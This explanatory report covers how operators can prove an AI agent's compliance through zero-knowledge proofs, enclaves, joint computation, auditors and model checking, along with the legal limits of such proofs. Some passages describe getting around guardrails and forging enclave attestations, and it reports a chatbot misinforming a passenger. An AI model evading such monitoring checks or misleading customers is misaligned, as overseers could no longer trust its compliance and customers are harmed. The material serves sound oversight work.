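In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that using zero-knowledge proofs for online age checks doesn't stop a website from asking for more than it needs, asking repeatedly, or collecting IP addresses and device details. It also expected people to face many more checks, so that someone who now shows an ID card two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several websites every day.

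Writing for the same organisation, Barnett (2026) makes a different argument in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets*: the issuer could track each use of a credential, and a government could press the issuer to cut someone off. Barnett adds that the European Union's age-check app enabled its zero-knowledge features only in a demonstration version. AVPA, a trade body for age-verification companies, replied that a well-designed system can prevent the issuer from learning where people use their credentials. That is a fair answer to the tracking claim, but it doesn't address the 2025 argument about what websites demand.

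The 2025 argument also applies to agents. A large client could require a small supplier to prove thirty facts about its agent every day as a condition of the contract. Zero-knowledge proofs weaken the supplier's objection that this would mean handing over its log, and each extra proof takes little extra work, so clients may well ask for more.

Operators, however, are usually in a stronger position than people facing an age check, because they are firms that can negotiate a contract specifying which rules the client may check and how often. The concern about issuers also matters less when an operator makes proofs from its own log, although a bank that signs the payment records has a similar role. The people whose data is in the log may have no such protection. In Gopalakrishna's example, the order amount is a retail client's personal data, but that person has no say in which questions the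 risk agent may ask, so the EFF's argument applies to them in full.

### Defences and their costs

Fixing the rules in advance is the most effective defence against repeated questions. In the Proof Gateway, the policy's owners sign each cap, so the agent asking for a proof can't choose its own. But the owners could publish a new version with a different cap every hour, so the operator should agree to answer questions about each day under only one version. Fett's draft lets a provider accept only questions it has defined. A client investigating an incident may need to ask something nobody anticipated, though, and would then have to negotiate.

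A fixed list of questions must also be short. AAMVA's *Mobile Driver's License Implementation Guidelines* recommends that digital driving licences include a yes-or-no statement for every age in a wide range, such as 16 to 85. For a 25-year-old, "over 25" is true and "over 26" is false, so anyone who obtains both learns the holder's exact age. The guidelines do let the holder control which statements to share.

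A query budget limits the number of answers. If the client may ask three extra questions about a total between 0 and 1,000, it can be sure of narrowing the total only to about 126 possibilities. The budget has to count refusals and cover all verifiers who might share their answers. Proofs that only one verifier can check would make shared answers less convincing, but wouldn't stop verifiers from sharing them. Fett also recommends limiting the rate of requests and watching for frequent aborts. A rate limit alone only delays the attack, since one question a day about the same log would still reveal the total of 745 in ten days.

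Padding hides how active the agent was. A circuit with 256 slots takes the same time to prove with seven entries as with 256. By the earlier estimates for Poseidon hashing, it would need about 350,000 constraints and take 2.5 to 12 seconds to prove on a laptop, while a circuit for only seven entries would take well under a second. A trading agent could send one proof every second, using dummy orders when it has no real ones. This would take about five minutes of processor time over a trading day of six and a half hours. But if the gateway could tell dummy orders from real ones, the padding would hide the agent's activity only from outsiders.

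Batching hides the timing of individual actions. One proof each night reveals much less than a proof before every payment, but it arrives too late to prevent a breach. If the operator holds payments until it has a full batch, it can check them in advance, but this delays the purchases. Gopalakrishna mentions padding and batching but doesn't test them. The paper also mentions private information retrieval, which would let an agent look up a rule without revealing to the registry which one.

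Differential privacy adds random noise to an answer to limit the effect of any single entry. For any two logs that differ in one entry, the probability of any set of answers differs by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If a single payment can be as large as 500, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 500/ε to the total.

Differential privacy works badly for a daily cap. With ε = 1, an agent that spent 745 would appear to have exceeded 1,000 about 30% of the time, and one that spent 1,345 would appear to have complied about 25% of the time. The operator would also have to prove that it hadn't chosen the noise itself. For a monthly total of 30,000, the same noise would average less than 2% of the total, so differential privacy is better suited to reporting spending trends than to enforcing a cap. Ten answers with ε = 0.1 each can reveal as much as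 one answer with ε = 1, so the client and operator still need a query budget.

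## When an enclave, joint computation or an auditor serves better

Zero-knowledge proofs suit a spending cap better than a ban on misleading messages. A language model would have to judge whether messages are misleading, and proving its verdict takes far more computation than proving that the log follows an exact rule. A proof also can't show why the agent did something. An enclave, a joint computation or a human auditor can check the same private log and avoid some of these limits, but the client and the operator then have to trust more people or hardware.

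### Running the check in an enclave

An enclave runs an ordinary program, so nobody has to turn the rule into a circuit. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to attest that guardrails had run. Guardrails are programs that screen an agent's messages and tool calls. In their setting, a developer wants to keep an agent's prompts secret but show users that a particular open-source guardrail screened each response.

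1. The developer loads a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, into the enclave. The enclave records the program's measurement.
2. The developer loads the private agent, whose inputs and outputs all pass through the wrapper.
3. For each request, the enclave signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and response.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes the hash.

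For the purchasing agent, the program could be a short script that takes the log as private input and adds up the payments. The enclave would sign the log's commitment, the rule and the result. Anyone could check the signature later, just as they could check a zk-SNARK.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave (34% on average). Signing took about 98 milliseconds and checking about 5. The enclave holds its whole operating system in memory, so it needed a larger server. That server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would have been enough without the enclave. Running it constantly would cost $4.61 a day, but a nightly check of the purchasing log would need an hour at most.

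The low overhead is most useful for rules that need a model's judgement. A content check with Llama Guard 3 took 0.55 seconds, so checking 10,000 messages one after another would take about an hour and a half. But in these tests an outside provider ran Llama Guard and saw the text. An operator with private messages would have to run Llama Guard in an enclave too.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that gets around it. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. They suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the developer.

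### Attacks on enclaves

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware behind it. Recent attacks have concentrated on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which are meant to protect a whole virtual machine from the computer that hosts it.

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 to inspect the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers used it to extract secret attestation keys, some from fully updated machines. An operator with such a key could sign an attestation that the approved script had found no violation, without running the script. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations.

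*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that makes chosen writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, an attacker can start a virtual machine with any software and replace its measurement with that of an approved program, so the machine passes attestation. Installing the device takes minutes, and the attacker does everything else in software.

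*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attacker redirects the memory accesses of AMD's security processor to another device, so the startup checks pass even though the memory protections were never set up. The host can then read and change the protected memory or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes a separate way for privileged software to extract data from SEV-SNP virtual machines. The Hacker News covered both attacks in November 2026 (*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*).

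These attacks are especially relevant to compliance because the operator, who has a motive to cheat, may own the server. The client should insist on a cloud provider where the operator can't touch the hardware or control the host's software. The attacks didn't target Nitro Enclaves, but a client that uses them has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

The operator also takes a risk, since an attack that reads the enclave's memory exposes the log. The connection to the enclave may be unsafe too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverts a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.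 An operator that checks the attestation and then sends its bank login to the enclave could therefore be sending it to an attacker.

### Computing the answer together

In a joint computation, the operator and the client exchange encrypted messages that let the client learn whether the log complies without learning what it contains. This needs no special hardware. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) uses garbled circuits, a technique from the 1980s. These circuits consist of simple logic gates instead of equations. For example, one gate might take two bits, "the supplier is approved" and "the payment is under 500", and output 1 only if both are 1.

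1. The operator picks two random keys for each wire, one for the value 0 and one for 1. The gate has two input wires and one output wire.
2. For each of the four input combinations, the operator encrypts the correct output key under the two matching input keys.
3. It shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to the client, along with the two input keys for the real data.
4. The client can open only one row. It gets an output key but can't tell whether that key means 0 or 1.

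The output key opens a row in the next gate, and so on through the circuit. The operator reveals what the keys mean only for the final output, which shows whether the agent broke the rule.

Henzinger and colleagues adapted this method to rules that depend on earlier events. The keys for the running total after one payment become input keys for the next, so the client carries forward a total it can't read. On the day of the six payments, the client would see no violation after the first five and a violation after the payment of 600.

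A second version also hides the rule from the operator. This would help a client that wants to catch purchases split to stay under 500, because an operator that knew about the check could split them differently. The client has to hide how the gates connect. It assigns each gate's output wire a random element g of a mathematical group, and labels each input wire fed by that output with gᵗ, where t is a fresh secret number. The operator can't tell which labels belong together. The operator raises every label to a secret power a for the value 0 and to another, b, for the value 1, and uses the results as keys. When the client opens a gate and gets gᵃ, it raises this to the power t to get the next gate's key. All gates are of the same type, so the operator learns only how many there are.

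On a personal computer, the hidden-rule version took from 0.23 seconds per event for an 89-gate circuit to about 20 seconds for a 5,700-gate circuit. Adding a payment to a total and comparing it with a cap takes roughly 600 gates, so each payment would take one to two seconds and 10,000 payments three to six hours. The known-rule version is faster because it avoids the group arithmetic.

Both versions assume that the parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn more than they should. That assumption is hard to justify for an operator whose compliance is in doubt. The operator prepares the encrypted gates, so it could put the "no violation" key in every row of the last gate without the client noticing. Henzinger and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each round has some chance of exposing cheating. If that chance were one in two each day, an operator that cheated for ten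 days would have about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection. Without such a safeguard, a zero-knowledge proof is the better choice for a suspicious client.

Koll, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring in the Dark*, also hide both the data and the rule, but both parties learn the result. They designed the system for machines such as drones and present it as stronger protection than a non-disclosure agreement alone. The result is a number that shows how far the data was from breaking the rule. With a spending cap, the client could use this number to work out the total. If the agent spent 745 against a cap of 1,000, the result would be 255, and the client could subtract it from the cap. An operator that guessed the rule was a cap on the total could work out the cap as well. To prevent this, the circuit would have to output only whether the number is negative.

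Koll and colleagues' software took about a second to check ten measurements against a simple rule, and the time grew steeply with the number of measurements. They consider it impractical for live monitoring beyond about 50 steps.

#### Splitting the log among several computers

*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by dividing the monitor's work among several computers. The operator splits each payment into random pieces and sends one to each computer. In the simplest version, the payment is the remainder when the sum of the pieces is divided by a fixed number, here 10,000.

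| Payment | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 6,113 | 8,250 | 6,057 |
| 310 | 2,904 | 7,711 | 9,695 |
| 180 | 5,032 | 1,466 | 3,682 |
| Sum | 4,049 | 7,427 | 9,434 |

Each computer adds up its own column. The three sums add up to 20,910, which wraps around to 910, the agent's total. The computers don't reveal these sums to one another. They exchange further messages to compare the hidden total with the cap, and reveal only whether the total exceeds it.

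With three computers, the tests took between 0.06 and 1.3 seconds per round. One test, which compares the number of people entering a building with the number leaving, resembles a spending cap. It took 0.07 seconds per round with ten doors. At that speed, checking 10,000 payments, one per round, would take about 12 minutes.

The operator only supplies the data, so it can't tamper with the check as it could with a garbled circuit. But the tests assume that no two of the three computers combine their data, because any two could together reconstruct every payment. If the client ran one computer, an auditor another and a trade association the third, the operator would have to trust that no two of them colluded, and the client would have to trust the other two to follow the protocol.

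A joint computation convinces only the parties who take part. As with an interactive proof, a recording of it wouldn't convince a lender who arrives later, so the operator would have to run the computation again with that lender. With a zk-SNARK, the operator could send everyone the same proof.

### An auditor who reads the log

A human auditor under a duty of confidence can check compliance with rules that can't be written down exactly. If the agent told a supplier that a competitor had offered a lower price, the auditor can ask to see the offer. If the agent made two purchases of 450 on the same afternoon, the auditor can ask whether they were really one purchase of 900. An auditor can also compare the log with bank statements, ask about other accounts and follow up on the answers.

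For exact rules, the auditor can run ordinary software over the whole log in seconds. Rules that require judgement take much longer to check. Reading 10,000 entries at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, so an auditor would usually read a sample. If ten of the 10,000 entries broke a rule, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Searching for suspicious patterns first and reading the matching entries in full works better.

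The operator has to show the auditor everything and rely on a contract or professional rules to keep it secret. If the auditor leaks the prices, the operator can sue but can't make them secret again. The client has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, particularly if the operator pays the fee. One signed opinion can satisfy many clients if they all accept the auditor. Jin and colleagues argue that no such auditor exists for agents that work across many platforms. That is less of a problem for a purchasing agent with one client, since the two firms can choose an auditor together.

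### Proving something about the system instead of its log

A clean log shows only that the agent complied on the days it covers. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove that a system can never break a given rule, while keeping the system secret. The method requires a formal description of the system's possible states and the transitions between them.

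The method gives every state a public label. For a spending cap of 1,000, states with a total of at most 1,000 could have the label 0, and all others the label infinity. The operator commits to the secret transitions, then proves that the system starts at a finite label and that no transition leads from a finite label to infinity, so the system can never overspend. For rules that require something to happen eventually, the labels count down until it happens, and they can't count down forever.

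One version accepts any finite system but reached its two-hour limit at around 4,000 states. A total counted in cents up to 1,000.00 has about 100,000 states. The other version handled about two million states, taking 25 minutes to make the proof and three to check it, but it accepts only systems made of simple rules with linear arithmetic. Berrang and colleagues also warn that the public labels may reveal something about the secret system.

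A language-model agent doesn't fit either description. Its next action depends on billions of parameters and all the text it has read, and a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. An engineer could instead describe the gateway that approves the agent's payments, and assume the agent might propose anything. The proof would then hold for any agent, as long as the operator runs that gateway and the agent has no other way to pay. But a gateway that enforces a cap is a short program with few secrets, so the operator could usually show the client the code instead.

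### Choosing a method

The purchasing agent's client could combine methods, such as a nightly proof that the agent stayed within the cap and a quarterly review of the messages by an auditor. The table's trust column does not cover whether the log is complete and true.

| Kind of rule | Who needs convincing | Time available | Whom or what they must trust | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limit on one action | anyone | milliseconds | the cryptography and the software | range proof |
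| Exact rule over a whole log | anyone, including later auditors | minutes to hours | the same, plus any trusted setup | zk-SNARK |
| Exact rule, or a verdict from a model | anyone | seconds | the chip maker and whoever controls the server | enclave |
| Exact rule that the operator mustn't know | one client | seconds per event | the operator, to follow the protocol | garbled circuit |
| Exact rule with frequent events | a group of monitors | about a second per event | the monitors, to follow the protocol and not pool their data | split log |
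| Judgement, or questions nobody anticipated | anyone who accepts the auditor | days or weeks | the auditor's discretion and independence | human auditor |
| Behaviour of a small secret program in every case | anyone | up to two hours | the operator, to run the program it described | zero-knowledge model checking |

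## What a proof settles in a dispute

People dispute what an agent did for several reasons, and an exact test on the log resolves only some of these disputes. For example, the purchasing agent's client may accept that the agent stayed within its spending cap and still refuse to pay for what it bought.

| What the parties dispute | Can a predicate on the log answer it? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
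| Did the agent keep to its limits? | yes, if the limits are exact | whether the log is complete and true |
| Did the client authorize this purchase? | partly, by matching it to a signed permission | who held the signing key, and what the supplier had reason to believe |
| What did the instruction mean? | no | the wording, earlier orders, habits of the trade |
| Was the agent deceived? | partly, by showing what text it received | whether the text was false, and whether it changed the decision |
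| Did the supplier deliver? | only if the log holds a receipt signed by someone independent | the goods themselves |
| Who bears the loss? | no | the contract and the law |

Whether a purchase counts as authorized can depend on whether the client's dispute is with the supplier or the operator. If the client led the supplier to believe that the agent could order on the client's behalf, a common-law court may hold the client to an order that exceeded a spending limit the supplier didn't know about. Evidence that the agent overspent would then help the client recover money from the operator, but it wouldn't cancel the order.

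### What card networks decide

Visa sorts card disputes into four categories: fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes. "Authorization" here means the card issuer's approval, so a cardholder who denies agreeing to a purchase disputes it as fraud. Processing errors, such as a duplicate charge or a wrong amount, come closest to what a predicate can test, because they involve comparing two records. Consumer disputes include claims that goods never arrived or didn't match their description.

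A dispute over an agent ordering the wrong product doesn't fit well into any of these categories. If the supplier sent what the agent ordered, the goods match their description. The purchase isn't ordinary fraud either, because the client gave the agent the means to pay.

Fixed checks already decide some card disputes. Under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rules, in force since April 2023, a merchant can defeat certain fraud claims by producing two earlier undisputed purchases on the same card, made 120 to 365 days before the dispute. Both must share at least two details with the disputed purchase, one of which must be the IP address or a device identifier. A circuit could check these conditions. But an agent company may buy for thousands of customers from the same servers, so a matching IP address would be weak evidence that a particular customer agreed to the purchase.

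Newer payment schemes identify the agent more directly. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests to merchants, and Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents their own payment tokens. The first version of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, also recorded what the customer wanted. Its Intent Mandate, for purchases made while the customer is away, contained a description in ordinary language and an optional list of product codes. With a list of codes, checking whether the agent bought the right product becomes a set-membership test like the one for approved suppliers. If there is only a description, the parties can still argue about what it means.

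### The wrong gloves

On the day the agent made five payments totaling 745, it paid Corey 300 for laboratory gloves. The client had written, "Get the usual gloves, or something just as good if it's cheaper." The client's staff normally wear nitrile gloves, but the agent bought latex ones, and two employees are allergic to latex. The client wants its 300 back.

Suppose the day's log has 40 entries and the agent's software labels each one with the order it concerns. Six of them concern the gloves: the instruction, a price query, Corey's product page, a message to Corey, the payment and the order confirmation. The parties could proceed like this:

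1. The client checks the day's compliance proof. Spending was within 1,000 and every payee was on the list, so neither side needs to argue about the limits.
2. The operator hands over the six entries, each with the hashes that link it to the Merkle root the client received that day.
3. The operator proves that there is no seventh entry for this order. The circuit sets a flag to 1 for each entry with the order's number and shows that the flags add up to six. The other 34 entries stay hidden.
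4. Both sides read the six entries. Corey's page described the latex gloves as "equal to nitrile for all laboratory work".
5. They argue about whether latex gloves were "just as good", whether Corey's description was misleading, and who should pay.

The proof in step 3 would take only seconds on a laptop. It is arguably more useful here than the proof of the spending cap, because it stops the operator from showing only the entries that help its case. But it depends on the labels. If the client had mentioned the allergies in a message about last month's order, that message would have a different number and stay hidden. The client could ask for a further search, such as one for every message containing the word "latex".

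The entries don't determine who should pay. If the client had told the operator about the allergies, the operator looks responsible. If the client hadn't, and Corey's description was false, the client may have a claim against Corey. If the client hadn't, but the description was defensible, the result depends on how a judge reads "just as good" and on the contract's terms about the agent's mistakes.

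*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* sets out a similar procedure for investigations. Its ledger stores hashes of what each agent received and sent, and both the sender and the receiver sign each record. After an incident, investigators check the signatures and the hash chain, ask the parties for the original content, and compare it with the hashes. If Corey had signed the record of its product page, it couldn't later deny what was on the page. The ledger can help investigators find where misleading text entered a chain of agents, though a missing record prevents them from tracing everything that came after it.

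The investigators can also rerun the agent's model on the recorded input, but how much this reveals depends on the model. The paper gave nine models the same prompts repeatedly, with randomness set as low as possible, and measured how closely each model's answers matched one another, character by character. The average match was 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. If the agent ran on a model as variable as Kimi K2.5, a rerun that chose nitrile gloves would be poor evidence that anyone had tampered with the original decision.

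Unclear instructions cause less trouble when the software leaves the agent little room to interpret them. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined a test in which agents handle customer service for a shop. It found two ambiguities in the shop's policy, but neither affected any of the 114 tasks, because the ordering software enforced 32 checks and blocked further changes once an order reached a final status. In the same family of tests, an airline's policy had more complicated eligibility rules that the software didn't check, so the agent had to interpret them. The purchasing client could likewise avoid the glove dispute by having the checkout refuse any product code the client hadn't approved.

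### How much of a policy is exact

After a computer has checked everything it can, people may still have to decide most of a policy's conditions. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) covers the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Translating all 84 of the rule's clauses about sending patient information into formal logic produced 881 basic conditions. Of these, 578 (66%) were subjective and needed a human decision, such as whether a hospital believes that a patient's death was suspicious.

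Many of those conditions were subjective only because of how hospitals kept their records. Garg and colleagues estimated that a modest design effort, such as standardizing message formats, would let a computer decide 402 of the 578. People would decide the other 176, or 20% of all conditions. A computer could then decide every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and none in six. These figures count conditions in the text of the law. The researchers had no data on how often each clause comes up, so the share of real cases that need a human could be quite different.

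Their algorithm marks each condition as true, false or unknown, simplifies the rule, and returns the part it could not decide. Suppose a clinic may send a patient's records only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. The log shows that the recipient is the patient's doctor and that the patient never consented. The auditor then only has to decide whether the stated purpose counts as treatment. If the log might be missing a consent form, the algorithm marks consent as unknown instead of reporting a violation. When someone finds the form, the algorithm can continue from the simplified rule.

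The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), added an implementation and an evaluation. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) presented an algorithm that audits encrypted logs for compliance with privacy policies. A zero-knowledge proof could divide the work in the same way, with the operator proving the exact conditions and opening only the records an auditor needs to check the rest.

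In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) examined 73 conditions from the rules of a working AI agent and 231 from the EU AI Act and the guidance of FINRA, which regulates US brokers. A fixed check could settle 49 of the 73 and 153 of the 231, or about two thirds of each. One rule often contains both conditions that a fixed check can settle and conditions that need judgment. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a computer can count the days, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material.

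Those shares are rough, because a language model assigned the reference labels and models disagree about which conditions count as exact. Of the 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as exact and Llama-3.1-70B classified 145. On the agent's own rules, all four models tested tended to label conditions that need judgement as exact. Even when all four agreed that a condition was exact, they were right only 83% of the time. An operator that let a model sort its rules could therefore prove compliance with a condition that nobody had really assessed. Rhodes proposes accepting a check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, responds when those fields change, and gives the same result when the record is reworded.

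Instructions for coding agents often lack information needed to check compliance. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. Of these, 83% concerned something a computer system could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But only 26.4% of those, or about 22% of all the policies, contained everything needed to check them. Most of the others depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests. If someone supplies those facts in advance, an operator could prove compliance with more than 22% of the policies.

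Whether a customer-service agent followed policy often depends on the conversation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) sorted an airline agent's 43 requirements and found that software could check 14 from the agent's next action alone. The other 29 depended on the conversation, earlier lookups or the order of steps. Software could check none of a retail agent's 28 requirements from the action alone. Fourteen of these depended on earlier lookups but not on the conversation, so a proof over the whole session might cover them. Another 13 depended only on the conversation, and to check them a circuit would have to recognize, for example, whether a customer had really agreed to something.

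The number of rules an operator codes also depends on how much work it is willing to do. Hong and colleagues wrote checks by hand for 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for medical-records agents. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate the same policy into code and covered more of it. In 300 runs with the handwritten checks in place, agents broke none of the 23 rules, but the wider set would have blocked 167 of those runs.

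That doesn't mean more than half the runs were dangerous. The wider set blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation first. The agent may have broken those two rules only because the benchmark gave it no one to ask. Even so, an operator could have truthfully proved perfect compliance with the 23 rules while saying nothing about the other 65.

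### The case for using proofs

Supporters of compliance proofs can point out that most checks are routine. The client usually only wants to know whether spending stayed within the cap, and checking a proof of this takes well under a second. In a dispute, the parties can set aside exact questions like this one, which a proof can settle, and spend their time on the others.

The parties to a dispute should also settle exact questions by exact methods. If they can establish by arithmetic that spending was 745, there is no reason to have witnesses argue about it. Similarly, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong et al., 2026) argues that leaving a requirement to a model's judgement, when a simple fixed check could enforce it, creates avoidable risk for little benefit.

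Proofs also give the operator grounds to open fewer records. In US federal courts, a party can demand documents only if they are relevant and the demand is proportionate to the needs of the case. An operator that has opened six entries and proved that no others carry the order's number can argue that the remaining 34 are irrelevant. The judge may not agree, but the argument is stronger than the operator's unsupported word. Opening fewer records also protects people whose data is in the log but who have nothing to do with the gloves.

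### The case against relying on them

Critics can reply that the operator usually chooses what to prove. After the client complains, the operator can privately test twenty statements about the log and publish proofs of only the three that sound best. For example, "The agent compared at least three offers before buying" might be true even if the agent ignored two of them. Each proof would be valid, but together they would be misleading.

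The contract can prevent some of this by fixing the predicates before anything goes wrong. For questions nobody foresaw, an arbitrator could choose the predicates after hearing both sides, which would also stop the client from extracting the log through repeated questions. Gopalakrishna leaves open who should define the predicates in practice and whether a failed proof should block an action or send it to a human. The contract should also cover what happens if the operator can't produce a proof because it has lost the log. A US federal court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them, which can be hard to show.

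A court can also order the operator to hand over the log. Commercial secrecy usually doesn't prevent this in the United States, where the judge can instead limit access to, for example, the other side's lawyers and experts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order disclosure once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive protects individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an employee injured by a defective product could use it, but the client couldn't use it to recover the price of the gloves.

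The strongest objection is that the other side often needs the context a proof removes. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested how much the context matters by having a second model check each change that an airline's customer-service agent proposed. In 104 runs, the correct outcome was to make a change. None of those runs succeeded when the checking model couldn't see the conversation, because it couldn't tell a legitimate change from a forbidden one. When it could read the conversation, 26% succeeded.

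A proof that Air Canada's chatbot had kept to a list of permitted actions wouldn't have helped either side in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), because the dispute was about what the chatbot told a passenger and whether he could reasonably rely on it. The passenger booked flights after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted another page on the airline's website. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed the passenger, and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. His main evidence was a screenshot of the conversation.

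An earlier case shows that even a complete record of an automated system's actions may not settle a dispute. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange left B2C2's trading program without its usual market data. The program fell back on a preset price and sold ether for about 250 times the market rate. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. The majority held that a program which only follows fixed instructions has no knowledge of its own, so the court had to ask what its programmer knew and intended when writing it. A log of the trades could not have shown that. The court ruled for B2C2, but its approach doesn't carry over easily to language-model agents, because their programmers don't specify each response.

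Some disputes are about whether a third party gave permission. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon said it had not. Evidence that the agent respected each customer's spending limit would be irrelevant to that claim.

Compliance proofs are still useful despite these objections, but an operator should expect them to help only in some disputes. A proof is most persuasive when the two sides agreed on the predicate before the dispute and disagree about a number, a list or a date. If they disagree about what someone said or meant, the operator should expect to open the relevant part of the log.

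### Proofs that convince only one person

Designated-verifier proofs can serve as evidence only for the person they were made for. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* uses them when it compares an agent's output with a rerun, so that the auditor sees neither text. This limit is deliberate, and each proof is tied to one auditor's key so that a compromised agent can't look for a more lenient auditor.

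One way to build such a proof is for the operator to prove "the log complies, or I know the client's secret key" instead of just "the log complies". The client knows that it hasn't given its key to anyone, so it concludes that the log complies. But the client could have used its key to make the same proof, so a judge learns nothing from it.

The small Schnorr example from the beginning, with arithmetic modulo 23, shows how the client could do this. The operator's secret is 7 and its public value is 2⁷ = 13. Let the client's secret key be 4, so that its public key is 2⁴ = 16. The operator is supposed to prove that it knows the secret behind 13 or the secret behind 16. This is an either-or proof like the one for hidden bits, so the two challenges must add up to a hash. The client, who doesn't know the 7, forges the proof as follows:

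1. For 13, it reuses the faked exchange from that example, with the opening value 18, the challenge 2 and the answer 9.
2. For 16, it starts honestly, with the random number 3 and the opening value 2³ = 8.
3. It hashes both opening values together with the statement. Suppose the result is 5. The second challenge must then be 5 − 2 = 3.
4. It uses its own key to compute the second answer, 3 + 3 × 4 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11.

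Both checks pass: 2⁹ and 18 × 13² are both 6 modulo 23, and 2⁴ and 8 × 16³ are both 16. The operator would have worked backwards for 16 and honestly for 13, but the finished proof would look the same. Even if the client gave the judge its secret key, this would only confirm that the client could have forged the proof.

Designated-verifier proofs suit routine monitoring, especially if the operator worries that its client will pass the results to a competitor. An operator that expects disputes should make ordinary proofs that anyone can check. If it has used only designated-verifier proofs, it can make a new one for the arbitrator, provided it still has the log and the blinding values.

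The operator should also sign each ordinary proof together with the log's commitment. Gopalakrishna's proofs already name both agents, but someone else could commit to invented amounts, make a valid proof about them and put the operator's name in it. Without a signature or a trustworthy record of who submitted the proof, the operator could claim that this had happened.

### What the law requires

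European data protection law gives operators a reason to use proofs, but doesn't require them. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and Article 25 calls for technical measures to implement that limit. Gopalakrishna argues that a proof implements it better than a promise of confidentiality, because the data never reaches the other party. The operator must still give a data protection authority access to the personal data it needs for its work.

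The GDPR also makes it harder to keep logs for years in case someone questions a proof. An operator may keep personal data only for as long as the data is needed. Possible legal claims can justify keeping some records, and the right to erasure has an exception for such claims, but the possibility of a lawsuit is a weak reason to keep every message indefinitely. The operator could delete message texts earlier and keep the payment records and hashes, as long as no disputed rule depends on the texts.

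Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, which creates a European digital identity wallet, mentions zero-knowledge proofs. Gopalakrishna cites it as describing the mechanism that the Proof Gateway uses between agents. The regulation does describe that mechanism, but the passage is in the introductory recitals, which aren't binding by themselves, and concerns personal data in identity wallets. The passage doesn't oblige a regulator or a court to accept a proof in place of an agent's log.

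The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can demand access to them. A proof could help an operator show an authority that it complied with a rule, but it wouldn't replace the log. As Gopalakrishna notes, the Act doesn't require logs to be cryptographically tamper-evident. An ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, though an agent that decides whether individuals get credit usually is. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

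#### Getting a proof into evidence

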